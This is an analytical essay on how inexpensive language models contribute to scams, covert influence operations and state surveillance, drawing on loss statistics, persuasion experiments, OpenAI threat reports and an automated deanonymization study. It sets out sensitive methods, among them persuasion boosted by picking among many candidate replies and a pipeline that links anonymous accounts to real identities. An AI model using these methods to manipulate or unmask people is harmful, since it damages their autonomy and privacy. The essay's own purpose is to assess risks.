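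Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that the labour of persuading victims limited scams run by humans, and predicted that language models would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. Two years later, insiders described only small trials of this kind. Even if the prediction comes true, a gang that leaves the last stage to a few specialists will still be limited by their time, and must choose which victims to pass on to them.

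Cheap conversation also weakens defences that rely on wasting scammers' effort. Herley proposed that defenders could create false positives, meaning targets that take effort to pursue and yield nothing. Some people already do this for fun by keeping scammers talking. A thousand such conversations would cost a scammer $40,000 at $40 each, but only $1,000 at $1 each.

### Voices and faces

A victim who has chatted for weeks with an attractive stranger may want to see her. The operators OpenAI banned used photographs copied from real models or influencers, and made excuses if a victim asked for more. Gangs can now also use face-swapping software to hold short video calls. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues reported synthetic faces, voices or pictures.

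One insider had worked in a team of men who posed as soldiers. They made video calls from a particular laptop with a face-swapping program, so the whole team could share one persona and use it on several victims at once. The software changed only the face, while a person listened to the victim and decided what to say. The calls were also rare and brief, so victims had little chance to notice flaws.

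Flaws in faked voices and video do show in longer calls. The FBI describes impostors in online job interviews whose lips don't quite match their words, or who are heard coughing but not seen to cough. But a caller imitating a relative in an emergency may need to convince a frightened person only briefly. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to such "distress" scams, which use cloned voices. Businesses reported losing about $30 million to business email compromise that involved AI, in which criminals sometimes used a cloned voice to ask an employee for a payment. This was 1% of the $3 billion in total reported losses to business email compromise.

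### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion, about 85% of them from fraud. It classed 22,364 of the complaints as AI-related. Those complaints accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total, including $632 million from investment scams.

These figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to mention. The FBI points out that total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap between that total and the $632 million doesn't support it, because the gap would be just as wide if most of the scammers had used no AI. The interviews with insiders are better evidence. If most cryptocurrency investment fraud comes from compounds like theirs, and workers there use ChatGPT daily, then AI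 had some part in much more than $632 million of losses.

The harm AI adds may be much smaller than the total stolen, because a gang that switched from Google Translate to ChatGPT might have taken most of that money anyway.

A survey can reach victims who never complained to the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, of whom 472 said someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. As far as the respondents could tell, 12% of these scams included AI or a deepfake. The margin of error is 5.2 percentage points, so the share could be from about 7% to 17% even if every respondent judged correctly.

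Gallup estimates that Americans lost $68 billion to scams that year. It multiplied the share of adults who said they had been victims (5.8%) by the adult population and the average loss ($4,371). A few very large losses strongly affect that average (the median loss among all the scams in the survey was $500), so the plausible range for the total is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion.

According to Fortune, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received reports of only $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. Gallup found that victims or their households reported just 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among those who told nobody, most thought a report wouldn't get their money back, and more than half didn't know where to send one.

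People report large losses more often than small ones, so dividing the reported losses by 13% would not give the true total. Federal agencies received reports of 3% of the scams that cost less than $125, but 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Dividing by 13% would give about $122 billion, nearly twice Gallup's estimate. The FTC's own correction produces a much higher total, $196 billion a year according to the Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025).

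| Source | What it covers | Total losses | Part involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Internet crime reported in 2025 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Fortune, citing the FTC | Fraud reported in 2025 | $15.9 billion | not given |
| Gallup | Survey estimate for 2025 | $68 billion | 12% of scams |
| Aspen Institute, citing the FTC | Estimate that includes unreported losses | $196 billion a year | not given |

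Gallup's two figures don't give a reliable estimate of how much money Americans lose to AI scams. Multiplying them gives about $8 billion, but the 12% is a share of scams, not of money, and scams that involve AI may be unusually large or small. In the FBI's data, the average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Even if AI scams were of average size, the two margins of error would allow any total from about $2 billion to $20 billion.

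News reports often blur these distinctions. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* names AI in a headline about the FBI's entire total, although the article puts the AI-related part at nearly $893 million. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* opens by saying that digital fraud is "skyrocketing due to artificial intelligence".

The FBI's figures give only limited support to that explanation. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million, and no such losses occurred the year before, it would account for about a fifth of the increase. The true share could be larger, since victims overlook some uses of AI. But losses were already growing quickly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, rising from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. Growth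 has since slowed from about 57% a year to about 27%, though it might have slowed more without AI.

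## What model size and volume contribute to influence campaigns

An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to change what a public believes or does. A romance scammer has to win one person's complete trust, but an influence operation can succeed by influencing a very large number of people slightly. Its effect on opinion is roughly the number of readers multiplied by the average change in a reader's opinion. A more persuasive model increases the average change, while a cheap model increases the amount of material but not necessarily the number of readers.

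The models in the experiments below are only modestly capable mostly because they are small, whereas GPT-3, which a Russian propaganda site adopted in 2023, was limited by its age.

### What a larger model adds to one message

GPT-3 could already write persuasive propaganda. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, describes an experiment that compared GPT-3's articles with ones from real foreign influence campaigns. The conclusion was that foreign actors could use GPT-3 to write such propaganda. The experiment did not establish how much more persuasive a larger model would be.

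*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) asked 25,982 American adults how far they agreed with one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. A control group answered straight away. The others first read a message of about 200 words arguing for the position, written by a person or by one of 24 language models. Twenty-two of the models were open-weight and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on the same 10,000 general examples so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. The other two, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were among the best models of the time. Each model wrote three messages for each position, 720 in all.

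A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position. Larger models did better, but the relationship was logarithmic. The effect grew by 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion.

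The researchers predict that persuasion will soon level off, based on an S-shaped curve that they had not planned in advance to test but that fitted the data somewhat better than a logarithmic curve. The S-shaped curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion. The logarithmic curve, which gets flatter but has no ceiling, implies a gain of 2.9 points, half of what an average message achieves. The sizes of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo are secret (the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each), so the data are least informative about the part of the curve where the two predictions differ most.

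The evidence about small models is firmer. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was about as persuasive as the two leading models, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. Small differences could have gone undetected, because each model wrote only 30 messages and some messages worked much better than others. I calculate from the published variation that this alone gives a comparison between two models a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

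The smallest models seem to have done badly because they often failed to write legible, on-topic messages that argued the right side. The researchers gave each message one point for each of these three qualities. Models that averaged two points or less persuaded nobody, while those that averaged close to three were persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect on persuasiveness. The two leading models already had full marks, so they could not score any higher.

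This analysis was exploratory, and larger models may have had other advantages that correlate with a high score. But it suggests that a propagandist mainly needs a model that can reliably write a coherent argument for the assigned side, and a model with 7 billion parameters could do that in 2024. Many people could also do the fine-tuning required. In a pilot study, a model that the researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 public examples persuaded people about as well as Meta's own version of the same model.

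Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 tailor messages to individual people and found that these were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In phishing, by contrast, personalisation nearly doubled the click rate at the German university. Researchers have a reason to open an invitation to a conference in their own field, but knowing someone's age and party does not necessarily yield a better argument about foreign aid.

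### Conversation, training and prompting

A chatbot can answer objections, which a fixed message cannot. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. But it found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

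Larger models were again more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training compute associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, which presumably differed only in their post-training, were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both probably much larger.

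The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain. In a second method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or above the older version of GPT-4o. Across the study, training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%.

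Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a small model can produce highly persuasive replies among a dozen attempts, but not that it can recognise them. A version of GPT-4o picked the reply at every turn, and the training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems, but a propagandist would need similar data, and a reply-picker small enough to run independently might do worse.

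Prompting is much easier. Of eight strategies tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, the most effective was a simple instruction to provide facts and evidence. It changed opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average.

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but those claims were also less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

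The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An anonymous propagandist has much less reason to check what a chatbot says than a campaign that cares about its reputation, because the mistakes mostly harm the people who believe them.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

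*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reached a more worrying conclusion about the best models of late 2025 than we would expect if size added little. In that case, they should not have been much more persuasive than their predecessors. The paper tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants.

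In the first experiment, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who supported lower tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average. A 30 to 60 second video of a person arguing for the same policy raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points and a human advertisement raised it by 5.9, but the advertisement's figure comes from an earlier study and the researchers had to adjust it for differences between the participants. All these figures are changes in the share of people who supported a policy, so they are not comparable with the average changes of opinion in the two studies above.

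The comparison with advertisements doesn't isolate the model's skill. The typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a minute. On immigration, the models' advantage over the video was 50%, about the same as the advantage of a conversation over a fixed message in the British experiments. Chen and colleagues also cite their earlier study, in which the older Claude 3.5 had no significant advantage over human persuasion. That is some evidence of progress, but they didn't test an old model in the new experiments, under the same conditions and with the same participants.

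The models did differ from one another. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded the most people and Grok 4 the fewest, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. But Grok 4 was one of the strongest models of its time on general tests, so this ranking is a poor fit for the idea that persuasiveness simply follows capability. The instructions mattered too:

| Model | Change with a plain instruction | Change when told to use facts and evidence |
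|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

The standard errors are between two and five points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.1 showed a similar one in the first experiment. The instruction that worked best in Britain can therefore make a model much less persuasive, and an operator can lose more persuasiveness by choosing the wrong prompt than the wrong model. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5, when given only the plain instruction, often urged people to do something, such as call their representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with such appeals, though people who were already being persuaded may have prompted the appeals.

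### What a paid survey cannot show

All of these experiments paid their participants. Those in the British study earned their fee after two turns of conversation but stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the discussion interesting. Still, they had come to a survey expecting to answer questions, whereas someone scrolling through social media can ignore a political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, since nobody knows how many people would willingly have a long, demanding political discussion with a chatbot outside a survey.

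The surveys also measured opinions immediately afterward. A month after talking to GPT-4o for about nine minutes, the British participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in opinion, but during a real election campaign they would also have heard from the other side. None of the experiments observed how anyone voted.

These problems matter less when comparing two models. If payment makes participants read more carefully, it does so for both models' messages. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a small model can match a large one than that either would move a real electorate by 6 or 10 points.

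### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study of a real operation that switched to AI. It examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites, mostly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. After that, its articles used original wording but still followed stories published elsewhere on the same day. One ended with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained remarks about the instructions, such as one to take a cynical tone toward NATO.

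The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier period before the switch. It also covered a wider range of topics, because its operators could now take a neutral report from Fox News or a Russian-language article and give it the slant they wanted. To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets were persuasive, the older one slightly more so, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Readers found the website equally credible in both cases.

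The increase in output is weaker evidence of AI's contribution than it seems. Copying and pasting already took very little effort, so the effort of writing can't have been what held the site back. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time. GPT-3 clearly provided text that a search engine could not trace to its source, with a political slant the original often lacked.

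The study did not measure how many people read the articles. In DC Weekly's best-known success, tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think that the thousands of ordinary articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when such a story appeared on it. That would give the volume a purpose even if hardly anyone read the articles. But a few invented stories, and the people who spread them, did most of the damage.

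### Why most campaigns have few readers

One case suggests that the reach of an AI-written tweet depends heavily on the account that posts it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets in response to a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each from a different account. The most successful got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827.

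The same model wrote both tweets in the same batch, yet one had about 2,600 times as many views as the other. The logarithmic curve suggests that a model a hundred times larger would add 5.8 points to the average message's effect, roughly doubling it. Doubling the number of readers would have the same total effect, and a popular account can increase readership by far more than that. People may view a tweet without reading it carefully, and the tweets' wording may have differed in appeal, but neither is likely to make up for such a large gap.

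Operations without an established audience usually reach very few people. In the same report, OpenAI describes a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. It belonged to a programme that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that also used Chinese open-weight models. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit view counts, and the campaign's most viewed picture on one art-sharing site had 108 views. By the user's own account, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The lack of an audience seems to have made the campaign largely ineffective.

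OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity on a single platform that spreads no further) to six. It later reported on campaigns about data centres and tariffs (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026) and on a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

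| Operation and likely origin | Audience that OpenAI found | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on data centres and tariffs, China | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Texts for the Rybar network, Russia | Tweets with between 57 and over 150,000 views | High 3 |
| Articles by an apparently invented academic, Russia | Up to 3,000 followers per Facebook page, and articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
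| Defence of an alleged cult leader, several countries | A few hundred followers per page, and articles in Argentine regional media | Low 4 |

The two operations with the highest ratings had almost no following of their own, but gained access to the audiences of real news outlets by getting articles published there. AI can help with this. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), an Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real outlets published under the names of fake journalists. The quality of the text does matter for such a campaign, because it has to satisfy an editor. The Breakout Scale does not measure how many people read the articles.

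Other ways of finding an audience still require people. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, describes Russian operatives who impersonated officials in Latin America and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. As in the scam compounds, they used the model only for routine language work, with ChatGPT translating, editing and writing reports for their superiors.

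These cases are not a representative sample, because OpenAI can describe only operations it has caught, and the most successful ones may be better at hiding. Most of those it caught used its products, and it sees little of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Low ratings also make OpenAI look better, since its model helped write the posts. But low readership is not limited to OpenAI's cases. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes an American site backed by large companies and political campaign groups that got almost no traffic. It also reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, now tracks more than 3,700 AI-generated news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. The total readership of such sites may not have grown as fast.

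### The case against alarm, and the reply

A sceptic can use this evidence to argue that AI has made only the writing of propaganda cheaper, and that writing was already the easiest part. Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election, years before ChatGPT, employed about 400 people, who published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or two or three each. It reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A model could write a week's items in an afternoon, but it could not supply the 470 pages, accounts and groups through which they reached people. Researchers still disagree about whether even this campaign had any concrete effect.

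The sceptic can add that people have limited time to read, so new false articles mostly compete with existing ones, much as new phishers compete with old ones for the same victims. Better writing helps little because the old propaganda was already persuasive, and the experiments suggest that tailoring it to the reader adds little. If all sides have equal access to AI, their campaigns may also partly cancel out.

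Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes an investigator who says that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns. On the sceptic's view, this would mean more firms with small audiences. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) covers a study by the analytics company Graphika of nine state-sponsored or similar campaigns. Graphika found that all nine had increasingly adopted AI, but the article reports that they often used it badly.

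Volume may work in ways that experiments with one message or one conversation can't detect. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points out that propagandists have long exploited this by posting the same text from many accounts. A language model can reword the text for each account, so the posts seem to come from independent people and are harder for platforms to detect. A small model can do this paraphrasing, and even if each message is weak, readers may come to believe that the opinion is common.

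A network of coordinated accounts could also try to build its own audience. One of the Chinese teams that OpenAI banned in 2026 planned to give its accounts believable daily lives, have them interact with one another and test which topics drew a response. If this worked, volume would help solve the distribution problem, but so far the team's posts have received little or no engagement. The warning about coordinated accounts describes a plausible mechanism, but the documented campaigns provide little evidence that AI has made it effective.

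The sceptic's argument is weakest for campaigns that aim to silence someone, because they target one person or the platform that person uses and don't need a large audience. The Chinese user's reports to ChatGPT described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about the replies. They also described dozens of fake accounts that imitated Hui's, so that people searching for the real one would find the fakes. OpenAI could not confirm whether or how any such complaints had been sent, but X had restricted Hui's account, and other accounts with the same name and picture appeared in search results. A small model could write thousands of such complaints, because each needs only to be good enough for an automated system to count it.

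## How error-prone models make mass surveillance cheaper

A state has to find its critics before it can harass them. The Chinese police already knew about Hui Bo's account, but many critics complain only in private conversations or under false names, among millions of people who are talking about something else. A language model can make the search much cheaper even if most of the people it flags are harmless, because it only has to reduce the number of people officials must check.

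The models in this section are modest in different ways. The hypothetical filter below is much less accurate than a careful human reader, and a real monitoring tool in China was apparently built around a small model. The models that identified the people behind anonymous accounts in the main experiment were among the best at the time and count as modest only because they are now old.

### Reading was the expensive part

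The security technologist Schneier (2023) argued that the internet had enabled mass surveillance and that AI would enable mass spying. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) explains the difference using the example of a private detective, who could put you under surveillance and report where you went, whom you met and what you bought, or spy on you by planting a microphone and report what you said.

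Surveillance became cheap once phones, card companies and email providers began recording where people went, what they bought and whom they contacted. Spying on what people said stayed expensive because somebody had to listen to the recordings. A government can search messages for forbidden words, but people can easily get around the list. Schneier suspects that Google stopped choosing ads based on the content of Gmail messages because keywords revealed too little to be useful to advertisers.

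AI can take over much of the listening and reading. Speech recognition turns a phone call into text, and a language model translates the text, summarises it and labels its topic. Models can also judge whether two accounts belong to the same person, and rank everyone by how closely they resemble the people the state is looking for, so that officials can start at the top of the list. Errors can build up from one step to the next, for example if a misheard word turns a joke into a threat in the translation, but an official who opens the file can still notice the mistake.

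Officials can also search conversations stored from the past. After a protest, for example, they can find out who discussed it beforehand, including people nobody suspected at the time. Schneier concedes that the tools miss important things and make mistakes, but points out that humans do too, and that software can be copied millions of times.

### A filter that is usually wrong

Suppose a state wants to find 1,000 people in a population of one million. A model examines everyone's messages, correctly flags 80% of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000. It flags 800 people correctly and 19,980 wrongly, or 20,780 in total. Fewer than 4% of the flags are right, even with an error rate of 2%, because the population contains 999 other people for every person the state wants.

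The filter still greatly reduces the work. If everyone sends 50 messages a day and a worker can read 4,000 a day (about one every seven seconds), the state needs 12,500 workers to read everything. It needs about 260 to read only the messages of the people the model flagged.

The next table compares this filter with a worse one and a better one. All the error rates are invented.

| | No model | Worse model | Model in the example | Better model |
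|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted people it catches | – | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Other people it wrongly flags | – | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| People whose messages officials read | 1,000,000 | 50,550 | 20,780 | 1,899 |
| Share of these people who are wanted | 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 47% |
| Readers needed | 12,500 | 632 | 260 | 24 |

Even the worse model removes 95% of the reading, so a state that could never have hired 12,500 readers may well be able to hire the 632 it would still need. The better model removes only another 5% of the original total, but it also catches 300 more of the wanted people, and it matters more to a state that can afford only a few dozen readers.

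The example assumes that the state can get hold of everyone's messages and that the wanted people don't change their behaviour. If they switch to code words or an encrypted app, the model will catch fewer of them, but the readers will still have to read just as many harmless messages.

### Who pays for the mistakes

A wrong flag costs the state very little if it only reads the person's messages, since a worker can read fifty in about six minutes. The flagged person loses some privacy, and may lose a job or be arrested if the worker misunderstands the messages. Suppose the workers clear 95% of the people the model wrongly flagged and recognise all 800 of the wanted people. The final list of suspects would still contain 999 innocent people, more than half of the total.

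The state's incentives change if it has to pay for this harm. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, V what finding a wanted person is worth to the state, c the cost of following up a flag, and D the harm to an innocent person from acting on it. A state that ignores the harm will follow up flags as long as

pV > c

A state that must compensate innocent people will do so only if

pV > c + (1 − p)D

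The model in the example flags about 25 innocent people for every wanted one. If officials act on every flag without reading further, V must be more than 25 times D, even if following up costs nothing.

Courts can impose such costs, and they can also stop the state from acting on a flag. A judge who asks for evidence against a particular person should not accept a flag when 96% of flags are wrong. At trial, the defence can question the system's error rate. But a court can do this only if it hears about the flag. If officials use flags only to decide whose messages to read, the people affected may never find out that they were flagged.

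Missed cases also matter more to an organization with a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to avoid harming people through carelessness. If the 1,000 people were children in danger, a child protection agency using this filter would overlook 200 of them and might have to answer for each one. But a government that wants to weaken an opposition movement can tolerate missing a fifth of its members.

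A surveillance model's mistakes may help a repressive government. According to Schneier, people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. If the police sometimes question people who have done nothing, others may avoid politics altogether because they can't tell what is safe to say. But wrongful arrests also anger people and waste police time, which limits the benefit to the government.

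If the model judged everyone again each month, it would probably keep wrongly flagging many of the same people, such as those who write in a dialect it handles badly. If its errors were random instead, it would flag more than a fifth of the innocent population at least once a year. Repeated errors would therefore put fewer innocent people under suspicion, but those people would have trouble escaping it.

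### Finding the person behind an account

Many people protect their privacy by posting under a false name. An investigator can often identify them from details such as a job, a city and an unusual hobby, but this can take hours. In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer traits such as location, occupation and income from a person's posts. They concluded that the danger came more from the lower cost than from any superhuman skill. A later system, AutoProfiler, extracted such traits with 85% to 92% accuracy, but humans still had to search LinkedIn to match the traits to a real person.

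In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated that last step too. They chose 338 users whose accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web by itself then tried to identify each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

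The agent's recall, the share of people it found, was therefore 67%, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. The filter in the example has higher recall (80%) but far lower precision (under 4%). Each identification attempt cost $1 to $4, so a state could run the agent on all 20,780 people in the example for about $21,000 to $83,000. The software that writes personal phishing emails also starts by building a profile, but the attacker there already knows the person's name.

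People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, so the agent would find fewer of those who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figure may be too high, but argue that their precision should hold for other users, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly about them more often. Even if wrong guesses were no more frequent, precision would fall because there would be fewer correct ones. If the agent could find only a tenth as many people and made the same number of wrong guesses, it would name 23 people correctly and 25 wrongly.

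The researchers also ran the agent on interviews with 33 scientists who really were anonymous. Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publishing the interviews. The agent named 11 of the scientists, and for the other 22 it gave no name or refused the task. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, but could not be certain.

To study larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed procedure. A model summarises what each account reveals. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the 100 accounts whose embeddings are most similar to the target's. A reasoning model then selects the best match, and a stronger one checks it and gives a confidence score. The attacker can ignore any match that scores below a chosen threshold. The next table gives the results for 987 LinkedIn profiles, each with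 a matching account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Embeddings and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The fewer mistakes an attacker will accept, the more a capable model helps. Adding the reasoning models roughly doubles the number of people found if one wrong answer in ten is acceptable, and increases it about tenfold if only one in a hundred is. Making the final check more thorough helps only at the stricter limit. A state that doesn't care about errors can therefore manage with a cheaper system. But this experiment doesn't show what a small model could do alone, because its reasoning models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and even the embeddings came from a commercial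 service.

People who write more are also easier to identify. In a test with users of Reddit's film forums, the method identified, at 90% precision, only 3.1% of those who had mentioned a single film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Lermen and colleagues also cite research in which even the best models struggled to identify the people in anonymised court rulings.

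A state that searches a whole population will mostly be looking for people who are not in its database. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their method can find 9% of the matches with 90% precision. This estimate is very uncertain, because that precision requires the method to give a false answer for no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no mistakes on those, the true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of its answers would be right.

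States often have easier ways to identify people than matching text. They can order a domestic phone company or website to reveal who owns an account, so text matching would help them mostly with foreign platforms. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes another way in an imagined crackdown on American protesters. Someone who once connects a TikTok account to an online shop for a discount leaves a record that ties the account to a real name, and the government can legally buy that record.

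### What states have built, requested and claimed

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that a state might use a small model for monitoring. It describes a group of banned accounts, probably from China, whose users were promoting a tool that would search X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for political discussion, especially calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China. They claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One user had ChatGPT correct code for the tool, and the model most often listed in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1-8B, a small model. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool.

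Later users mostly asked for documents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would find political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related and high-risk". The proposal did not define this category, so nobody can say how often such a system is wrong, and a person it flags cannot prove a mistake.

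| OpenAI's report | What the users wanted or described | What existed | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Tool to find calls for protests | Code, most often naming a small model | Users' own claims |
| October 2025 | Social media "probe" and a warning system for Uyghurs' travel | Plans, proposals and promotional text | None |
| February 2026 | Monitoring and profiling with models run locally | Trials of three models, according to the user | None |
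| June 2026 | System to watch "key persons" online | General advice on storing data | None |

The February 2026 entry is about the same police-linked user whose colleagues ran propaganda campaigns. The user said teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures, and that the province had 300 people working on influence operations. At the reading speed in the example, 300 people could follow the messages of only 24,000 others, even if they did nothing else. The user also described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but OpenAI does not link the arrest to an AI system.

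The users in the June 2026 case wanted software that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by people they called "key persons", analyse their videos and warn of risks. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave them about 500 words on how to store and manage data, but no ideas for collecting it.

These reports are good evidence that people connected to the Chinese state want such systems, but they show little about how well the systems work. None includes a measured error rate. As with the propaganda campaigns, OpenAI sees only part of the activity, and a ministry with its own programmers and models could have much more advanced systems.

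Democracies also buy surveillance tools, and outsiders know little about how accurate those are either. According to a report by the news site 404 Media, quoted in Cushing's *surveillance tech*, a leaked document about the American immigration agency ICE shows that officials have access to phone location data and face recognition apps. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, says that companies such as Palantir are combining Americans' personal data in huge government databases. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, warns that a network of cameras meant to read licence plates can now track dissenters. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI in many ways, including to analyse huge amounts of public and private data, almost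 entirely in secret.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

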